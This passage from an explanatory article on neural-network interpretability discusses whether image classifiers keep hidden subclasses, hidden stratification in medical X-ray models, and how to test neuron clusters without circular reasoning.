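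The probe classified over 93% of the test images correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. If the layer had distinguished only the merged classes, a probe could have scored no more than about 50%. Step 4 uses the true labels to choose the better of two matchings for each pair, but this could raise a guessing probe's score only slightly. The method did rely on prior knowledge that each merged class had two parts.

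The groups were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training images. DenseNet, another type of image classifier, gave similar results, but VGG failed to distinguish the two halves of a merged class even early in training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why.

This exception matters because Vu and colleagues used a VGG for their experiment with animals and objects. When they planted subclasses in it, they froze the weights up to the sixth convolutional layer so that the second round of training couldn't erase what the network had learned. Their success with planted subclasses is therefore no evidence that a VGG would keep them without frozen weights.

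### Collapsed but still separable

Yang and colleagues also confirmed that their ResNet-18 approached neural collapse, with its representations of the images in each merged class gathering around one point. The probe could still succeed because the collapse was incomplete, and groups can be linearly separable however small the distances between them.

For example, suppose a layer of one neuron places cats at 0, ships at 0.01, deer at 1 and trucks at 1.01. The variance between the two merged class means is 0.25, which is 10,000 times the variance within each merged class (0.000025). On a plot, the four classes would look like two points. A boundary at 0.005 still separates cats from ships, but a probe needs a weight of 200 to give cats and ships scores that differ by 2, compared with a weight of about 2 for the merged classes. A probe with a strong penalty on large weights could therefore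 fail to separate the subclasses.

In the trained ResNet-18, images from the same original class were still closer together than images from two classes that shared a label. During training, the images had also grouped by original class before they grouped by merged class. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues split every class at random into two, giving 20 labels. The images again formed ten groups first, so these groups must come from the images rather than the labels.

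A formula in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) helps to explain why coarse labels don't necessarily remove such groups. If a network predicts fine labels and adds up their probabilities to predict coarse ones, its loss has two parts:

fine loss = coarse loss + loss within the coarse classes.

Suppose an image shows a 2, and the network gives "2" a probability of 0.6 and all the even digits together 0.9. The fine loss is −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.51, and the coarse loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. The remaining −ln(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.41 measures how well the network identifies the 2 among the even digits (the parts add up before rounding). Training on even and odd reduces only the coarse loss, so it doesn't directly reward the network for telling 2s from 4s. It doesn't directly penalise this either, as long as the readout ignores the difference.

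Coarse training can still change a layer considerably. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) compares a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes with one trained on only four broad categories. The four categories moved apart in the second network, and the paper concludes that its layer was organised differently rather than being a blurred version of the first. The comparison plots only the two directions with the most variation, so finer groups could remain in other directions.

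### Similar subclasses blur together

Cats and ships look so different that a network can easily separate them even when they share a label. Real categories usually contain things that resemble each other, so Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes. Its creators had sorted the classes into 20 natural groups, such as aquatic mammals, and Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 using these groups as labels.

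The network kept some subclasses apart but not others. Bicycles and motorcycles mixed with each other but stayed apart from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs mixed with lobsters, while the other three invertebrates in their group remained more distinct. When Yang and colleagues assigned the 100 classes to 20 groups at random, the subclasses were much better separated. The number of labels was the same, so the likely reason is that the classes within each random group were less alike. However, these comparisons rest on t-SNE plots, which can distort distances and don't directly test linear separability.

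Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in artificial data, where they could control how similar the subclasses were. They also proved, for a simple network with one hidden layer, that two clusters with the same label can end up far apart relative to the spread within each. The theorem requires the number of examples to be much smaller than the cube root of the number of input dimensions. With ten examples, the data would need far more than 1,000 dimensions. The theorem shows that coarse training can preserve subclasses, but it doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of only 3,072 numbers each.

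Tartaglione and Grangetto trained a LeNet only to tell even digits from odd ones, but still found some digit groups in it. Visible differences between digits could also explain these groups.

### Training that erases subclasses

Supervised contrastive learning trains a network to give similar activations to images with the same label and different activations to images with different labels. Training therefore penalizes variation within a class, even if a readout could ignore it. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) studies the resulting "class collapse", in which no linear classifier can tell a class's subclasses apart better than chance.

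They trained a ResNet-18 in this way on the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100 and used linear probes to predict which of the 100 classes each new image belonged to. The probes' accuracy rose during the first 200 passes through the training images and then fell, while accuracy on the 20 groups did not fall. The network had apparently learned some subclasses and later lost them.

In the final comparison, the probes had an accuracy of 26.1% across the 100 classes. If the layer held no information about the subclasses, a probe could reach at most 20%, even if it always identified the right group, so this network had not collapsed completely. When Xue and colleagues added an unsupervised loss, which rewards the network for telling individual images apart, accuracy rose to 41.4%.

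The contrast with Yang and colleagues' 1,000-pass experiment suggests that the loss matters, but the two experiments also grouped classes differently. Yang and colleagues merged dissimilar classes in that experiment, whereas Xue and colleagues used natural groups, some of whose members also blurred together in Yang and colleagues' network. Isolating the effect of the loss would require training the same network on the same groups with each loss.

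Xue and colleagues also show that subclasses can disappear on the training images but remain separable on new ones. Suppose two training images have the same class but subclass values s = 1 and s = −1. The first also has a speck of noise n₁ = 1, and the second has a different speck n₂ = 1. The score s − n₁ + n₂ is 0 for both images, so the subclasses seem to have collapsed into one. New images without these specks get scores of 1 and −1, which separate the subclasses.

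A score whose weights are all 0 gives the same result on the two training images, but it also loses the subclasses on new images. Xue and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, the solution with the smallest weights loses the subclasses in much the same way. They suspect that ordinary training favours such simple solutions, which would explain why their network unlearned the subclasses, but they haven't proved this for deep networks.

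Contrastive training doesn't always erase subclasses. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) derives guidelines for balancing the supervised and unsupervised losses to keep subclasses distinct, and supports them with experiments on artificial and real data. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) reports that a network trained to match images of organisms with their taxonomic names preserved differences within species. These differences lay in directions perpendicular to those that distinguish species, so they needn't affect a probe for species, and another probe could still detect them.

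### Hidden groups with different error rates

In medicine, a subclass can matter because the network often fails on it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "hidden stratification" for unrecognised groups within a class that may affect a model's performance.

Their main example is pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. In a reproduction of CheXNet, the AUC for detecting pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for untreated cases without one, which are the most dangerous. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected patients who were already being treated.

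Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then ran k-means on the activations of the network's last hidden layer and looked for clusters with very different error rates. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The clustering didn't use their drain labels, so this layer held information about drains even though the network's training labels didn't include them. However, training rewarded the network for detecting drains because they help to predict pneumothorax, whereas telling cats from ships didn't help with the merged labels.

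Clustering activations did not always separate the subclasses. On X-rays of bones and joints, the two clusters contained similar shares of images with metal hardware (29% and 26%), even though the network did much better on those images. As *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out, training encourages networks to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label. Clustering can't reveal a difference that the network has discarded.

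Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, therefore clustered chest X-rays using features from a separate, non-medical image model, along with the predictions of the network they were studying, which detects enlarged hearts. Their method is a version of the one in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), which finds groups in one set of images and then assigns new images to them.

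Accuracy on 22,281 test images ranged from 61% to 92% across 15 discovered groups, and in 11 of them it differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images. Groups based on recorded attributes such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray had a narrower range, from about 80% to 95%. Two of the discovered groups had similar descriptions, but the network detected 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other, which suggests that the available records lacked something relevant.

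Part of the wide range comes from how Bissoto and colleagues formed the groups. In the least accurate group, the network labelled nearly everyone as having an enlarged heart, so it detected 98% of the true cases but correctly ruled out the condition in only 2% of the other patients. Clustering partly by the network's predictions makes such a group likely. The other features used for clustering came from a different model, so the groups don't show that the network itself kept these subclasses.

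### Single goldfish and shoals

Vu and colleagues looked for subclasses in pretrained networks. ImageNet has one label for goldfish and one for bees, so training on these labels did not directly require Inception-v3 to divide either class. They grouped the images of each class into four clusters by the activations of its critical neurons. One goldfish cluster showed mostly single fish and another mostly shoals. One bee cluster showed single bees, and another mainly showed a large flower or several flowers.

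Neuron 322 distinguishes the two goldfish clusters because it is active in only one of them. Neuron 305 does the same for the bees. Neither neuron was among the most active for its class.

These groups fit Yang and colleagues' finding that a network can keep visibly different subclasses separate even when they share one label. But Inception-v3 may have learned these distinctions to recognise other classes. For example, ImageNet also has a label for daisies, so training rewards the network for recognising flowers. The same neurons could then divide the bee images as a side effect.

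The evidence for what the clusters mean is sample images and plots of activations. To test how well the description fits, people who don't know which cluster each image is in could label every image as a single fish or a shoal. Repeating the selection of neurons would also help, because Vu and colleagues set the precision at only 0.6 for this network.

Even a perfect division into single fish and shoals wouldn't prove that the network has two mechanisms. Suppose a network recognised goldfish just by adding up the orange in an image. It would process every image in the same way, but its activation would usually be higher for a shoal than for a single fish. Vu and colleagues think their clusters support the idea that the network processes the two groups differently, but they don't examine how mechanisms are connected to visible concepts.

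Switching off neuron 322 would be a poor test of whether the two groups use different mechanisms. If its activation is already zero in one group, setting it to zero can't change anything there, so the effect would differ between the groups either way. Switching off neurons that are active in both groups would be more informative, because it could show whether the goldfish score depends on different neurons in each.

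### Reliable and unreliable pneumonia warnings

For CheXNet, the true diagnoses provide a better check on the groups. Vu and colleagues examined 2,978 chest X-rays, of which the network labelled 1,035 as pneumonia. They found a reliable group of 180 as well as the unreliable group of 150. The table adds approximate 95% ranges, which treat the X-rays as independent, and a row for the remaining images, which assumes the two groups don't overlap.

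| X-rays labelled "pneumonia" | Number | Share that showed pneumonia | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,035 | 60.6% | 58–64% |
| Reliable group | 180 | 91.3% | 86–95% |
| Unreliable group | 150 | 36.7% | 29–45% |
| All others | 705 | about 58% | 54–61% |

(No whole number out of 180 gives exactly 91.3%, so the size of the reliable group may be rounded.)

Choosing the best and worst of several clusters exaggerates the differences between them, but not by nearly enough to explain these results. The ranges would also be too narrow if the groups included several X-rays of the same patient. In CXR14, the collection used to train CheXNet, patients have 3.6 X-rays on average. If patients in the unreliable group had as many, and all the warnings for a patient were right or wrong together, the group's range would roughly double in width to 22–51%. That would still be below the overall precision,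 though a few patients with very many X-rays could widen the range further.

Pneumonia was present in 1,035 of the 2,978 X-rays (35%), so a warning in the unreliable group was right hardly more often than a random pick would have been.

Precision also depends on how common the disease is. CheXNet detected about 61% of the pneumonia cases and gave false alarms for about 21% of the other X-rays. If these rates stayed the same but only 5% of X-rays showed pneumonia, 13% of its warnings would be right. A hospital therefore couldn't expect the precisions in the table to hold for its own patients, even if the same two groups appeared among them.

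Vu and colleagues don't report checking their groups on new X-rays. The clustering didn't use the diagnoses, so it can't have fitted the groups to the network's errors. But the groups may depend on features of this collection, such as the equipment at one hospital. To test this, researchers would have to keep the selected neurons and cluster boundaries fixed, assign new X-rays to the groups and measure the precision again. Bissoto and colleagues used separate images, which shows that such a check is practical.

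It's also unclear how much the critical neurons contributed. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found groups with different error rates in a reproduction of CheXNet by clustering all the neurons of one layer. Running both methods on the same X-rays would show whether selecting neurons first separates the groups more clearly.

The evidence for different mechanisms is stronger in CheXNet than in Inception-v3, because heat maps of what influenced the network show that its false alarms came mostly from the edges of the images. Vu and colleagues compare this with a 2018 finding by Zech and colleagues that a pneumonia network had learned to detect a metal token specific to one hospital. If CheXNet's unreliable warnings come from a similar shortcut, covering the edges of the X-rays should remove many of them but leave most of the reliable ones.

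## How can probes and critical neurons be combined without circular reasoning?

If k-means divides a class into groups based on the activations of critical neurons, a linear probe on the same neurons can always predict each image's group exactly, apart from ties, so high probe accuracy doesn't confirm the groups. K-means assigns each point x to the centre μ_k with the highest linear score, 2μ_k·x − |μ_k|², and a linear probe can compute the same scores.

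### Perfect accuracy without any groups

Suppose a neuron's activations are spread evenly between 0 and 10. K-means with two clusters puts the centres at 2.5 and 7.5 and splits the data at 5. A probe trained to predict the cluster can learn the same split and reach 100% accuracy, even though the data contain no separate groups.

Testing the probe on new images doesn't expose the circularity, because the same cut assigns them to clusters. Shuffling the cluster labels doesn't expose it either, because accuracy on new images then falls to about 50% and the probe passes that control too. If the clusters come from ten critical neurons, a probe on the whole layer can still reproduce them by ignoring the other neurons.

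A probe on an earlier layer can fail, so it can help show where in the network the grouping becomes linearly readable. But it can't show that the grouping isn't arbitrary. Yang and colleagues' probe on k-means clusters was informative only because they compared its predictions with the ten original classes, which k-means hadn't used.

### Gaussian mixtures and agglomerative clustering

A Gaussian mixture describes the data as a blend of bell-shaped groups. Each group has a share π_k of the points, a mean μ_k and a covariance matrix Σ_k, which describes its spread in each direction. The method usually assigns x to the group with the highest value of

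ln π_k − ½ ln det Σ_k − ½(x − μ_k)ᵀΣ_k⁻¹(x − μ_k).

If all groups share one covariance matrix Σ, the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same for every group and cancels. The remaining score is linear, so a linear probe can again reproduce the clusters perfectly.

If the covariances differ, the boundaries can curve. For example, take two equally common groups on a line, both with mean 0 but with variances of 1 and 9. Points between −1.57 and 1.57 are assigned to the narrow group, and all other points to the wide one. No single cut can reproduce this, but a probe that also received the square of each activation could, so the check would be circular for that probe instead.

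Agglomerative clustering starts with every point as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. The resulting clusters needn't be linearly separable. If similarity depends on the closest pair of points, for example, the method can return a ring as one cluster and a clump at its centre as another, which no straight line can separate. A linear probe can therefore fail on real groups. A probe's success is also little evidence that the groups are real, because the method joins nearby points, and a flat boundary may separate the resulting clusters fairly well even in data without structure.

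### Testing whether the clusters differ

A significance test for a difference between the clusters' average activations is also circular. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) illustrates this by clustering points from a single Gaussian distribution into two groups, which differ only because of the split. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, found the same problem in real images. They divided 1,500 MNIST images of the digit 0 into six clusters by their pixels, and an ordinary test gave extremely small p-values for every pair of clusters.

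Clustering half of the images and testing the other half doesn't solve this. In the example of evenly spread activations, new images below 5 have an average of 2.5 and those above 5 have an average of 7.5. The difference is just as large as before, because we sorted the new images by the same activations we then compared. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, showed by simulation that such a test produces far too many false positives for agglomerative clusters, and Chen and Witten showed the same for k-means.

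Both papers correct the test by considering only datasets that would produce the same clusters. The corrected p-value is how often the cluster averages in those datasets would be at least this far apart if the true means were equal. In one of Chen and Witten's examples, two averages are 4.37 apart, but k-means would return different clusters if they were less than 3.59 apart. The test therefore compares 4.37 only with distances above 3.59, so the gap is less surprising. For the clusters of zeros, the corrected p-values were much less extreme, and most of the cluster pairs with small p-values also looked different.

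These tests assume that features are normally distributed, but ReLU activations aren't, because many are exactly zero. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds a small amount of randomness to the clustering, which makes real differences easier to detect. Even a valid test shows only that the groups differ in some way, which could be the slant of the handwriting rather than the digit. It can't show that the network uses the difference.

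### Choosing neurons on the test images

Choosing and testing neurons on the same images is also circular. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, demonstrated this using brain scans of people judging pictures of objects. They used all the recordings to choose voxels (small volumes of brain tissue) whose activity differed between experimental conditions, and only then split the recordings into training and test halves.

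A linear classifier appeared to identify both the kind of object and the person's task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same analysis gave equivalent results on random numbers. When Kriegeskorte and colleagues chose the voxels without using the test recordings, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and the task, and to about 75% for the kind of object. Researchers therefore have to split the data before the selection. In cross-validation, which tests on a different part of the data in each round, they have to repeat the selection every round.

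Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008.

The distortion is larger when there are more neurons or fewer images. Among 84 independent neurons unrelated to a score, the strongest chance correlation with it would typically be about 0.04 across 5,000 images. With 10,000 such neurons and 100 images, it would be almost 0.4. The distortion is therefore probably small for LeNet, but it could be serious for a language model with many neurons tested on few examples.

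Selecting an extreme group causes a similar error. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes researchers who group neurons by their initial activity and then find that the weakly responding ones have become more active. Some of these probably had low readings by chance, so we would expect an increase even if nothing had changed. This is another reason to check CheXNet's unreliable group on new X-rays.

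### A procedure for a new network

The procedure below is designed to avoid these errors. The last column compares it with what Vu and colleagues did for their two LeNets. They trained LeNet A first to recognize the ten digits and then to classify them as even or odd, and they trained LeNet B only to classify digits as even or odd.

| Step | Mistake it prevents | In *NeuCEPT* |
|---|---|---|
| Split the images into three parts | Confirming a pattern on the images that suggested it | No split reported |
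| Probe every layer for the task labels, with shuffled labels and an untrained copy as controls | Crediting training with separability that comes free | Probes, but no controls reported |
| Select neurons on part one | Choosing neurons that happen to fit the test images | Done on test images |
| Cluster on part two | Letting accidents of the selection shape the clusters | Done, but no separate images reported |
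| Compare the clusters with outside labels on part three | Mistaking an arbitrary cut for a meaningful group | Digit labels, but no separate images reported |
| Repeat with random neurons and the whole layer | Crediting the selection with what any neurons would show | Comparison with four attribution methods only |
| Intervene on the neurons | Mistaking readable information for information the network uses | Noise test, but not for each cluster |
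| Repeat with new random starts and without digit training | Mistaking a quirk of one network for an effect of training | Network B, but no repeated starts reported |

MNIST's 10,000 test images include about 4,900 even digits, so splitting these into three parts would put about 1,600 in each, or roughly 330 of each even digit. In a medical collection, all X-rays of one patient should go into the same part.

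A researcher could fit the even/odd probes on part one and score them on part three. The untrained copy is important because even a network with random weights can appear to contain information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows this with a randomly weighted BERT, where a simple probe on the activations for 300 film-review sentences predicted sentiment better than chance. The paper suggests comparing a result with those from B randomised versions. If the real result beats them all, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so twenty versions are enough to get just under 0.05.

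**Selecting neurons.** Vu and colleagues ran the knockoff selection 50 times to make the results more stable. One run took about two or three seconds per layer for LeNet and 17 to 26 seconds for VGG, so repeating it takes little time. However, the precision guarantee applies to a single run and doesn't automatically extend to a list combined from 50. To measure how much the list depends on the images used, a researcher would have to resample part one rather than rerun the selection on the same images.

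The researcher should fix the clustering method and the number of clusters before looking at the digit labels in part three, because trying many combinations makes it easier to find a good match by luck. Vu and colleagues used k-means, Gaussian mixtures and agglomerative clustering with various numbers of clusters, though they plotted results across a range of settings rather than only the best one.

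To compare the clusters with the digits, the researcher assigns each image in part three to the nearest cluster centre from part two, then calculates the entropy of the digit labels within the clusters. Splitting the data works here because the digit labels don't come from the activations. If five clusters were unrelated to the five even digits, the entropy would be about 2.32 bits, and with 1,600 images chance would typically lower it by less than 0.01 bits. If no fine-grained labels exist, people who don't know which cluster each image belongs to can label the images.

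Images of the same digit look alike, so clustering them better than chance isn't enough. Chen and Witten clustered the pixels of 500 images each of 0, 1, 3 and 8 without a neural network, and the four clusters were 94% 1s, 84% 0s, 72% 3s and 62% 8s. The researcher should therefore also cluster the raw pixels, the whole layer and at least 20 random sets of ten neurons for comparison.

If the random sets match the digits equally well, information about the digits is probably spread across the layer. If the whole layer does equally well, choosing critical neurons may make the groups easier to describe, but it isn't needed to find them. Vu and colleagues compared their selection with four attribution methods, which tested whether it was better than other rankings, but not whether any ranking was needed.

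A probe can now add information that the clustering didn't guarantee. The researcher fits it to the digit labels rather than the cluster numbers, using parts one and two, and tests it on part three. Its accuracy shows how close the digits are to being linearly separable, even if the clusters match them only roughly.

**Intervening.** Suppose the clusters in A match the digits, and the researcher wants to know whether A recognises different even digits in different ways. This can be tested by changing neurons before the last hidden layer. Such a change passes through later activation functions, so it can affect 2s and 4s differently. In the last hidden layer, adding 1 to a neuron with weight w raises the "even" score by w for every image, because the score is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. The researcher should compare the effects of the earlier-layer changes between clusters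 on part three, and with the effects of changing random neurons.

Redundant neurons can hide the effect of changing other neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that several incompatible explanations can fit a network equally well. If different sets of neurons pass the same tests, researchers should report all of them.

Vu and colleagues compared the clusters' entropy in a network with digit training and one without it. Entropy was consistently lower in the network with digit training, which suggests that it contains digit groups. They measured entropy at several layers and with several clustering methods, but these measurements aren't independent repetitions if they all come from the same two networks. Even if digit training had no effect, a network with it would have lower entropy than a network without it half the time. Training more networks of each kind would help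 show whether digit training caused the difference.

With five networks of each kind, if digit training had no effect, the probability that all five networks with it would have lower entropies than all five without it would be 1 in 252. The comparison should use the entropies or the groups of images, because a given neuron in one network generally has no counterpart in another. Vu and colleagues' even/odd LeNets have 61,026 weights each, so training ten of them would take little computing power.
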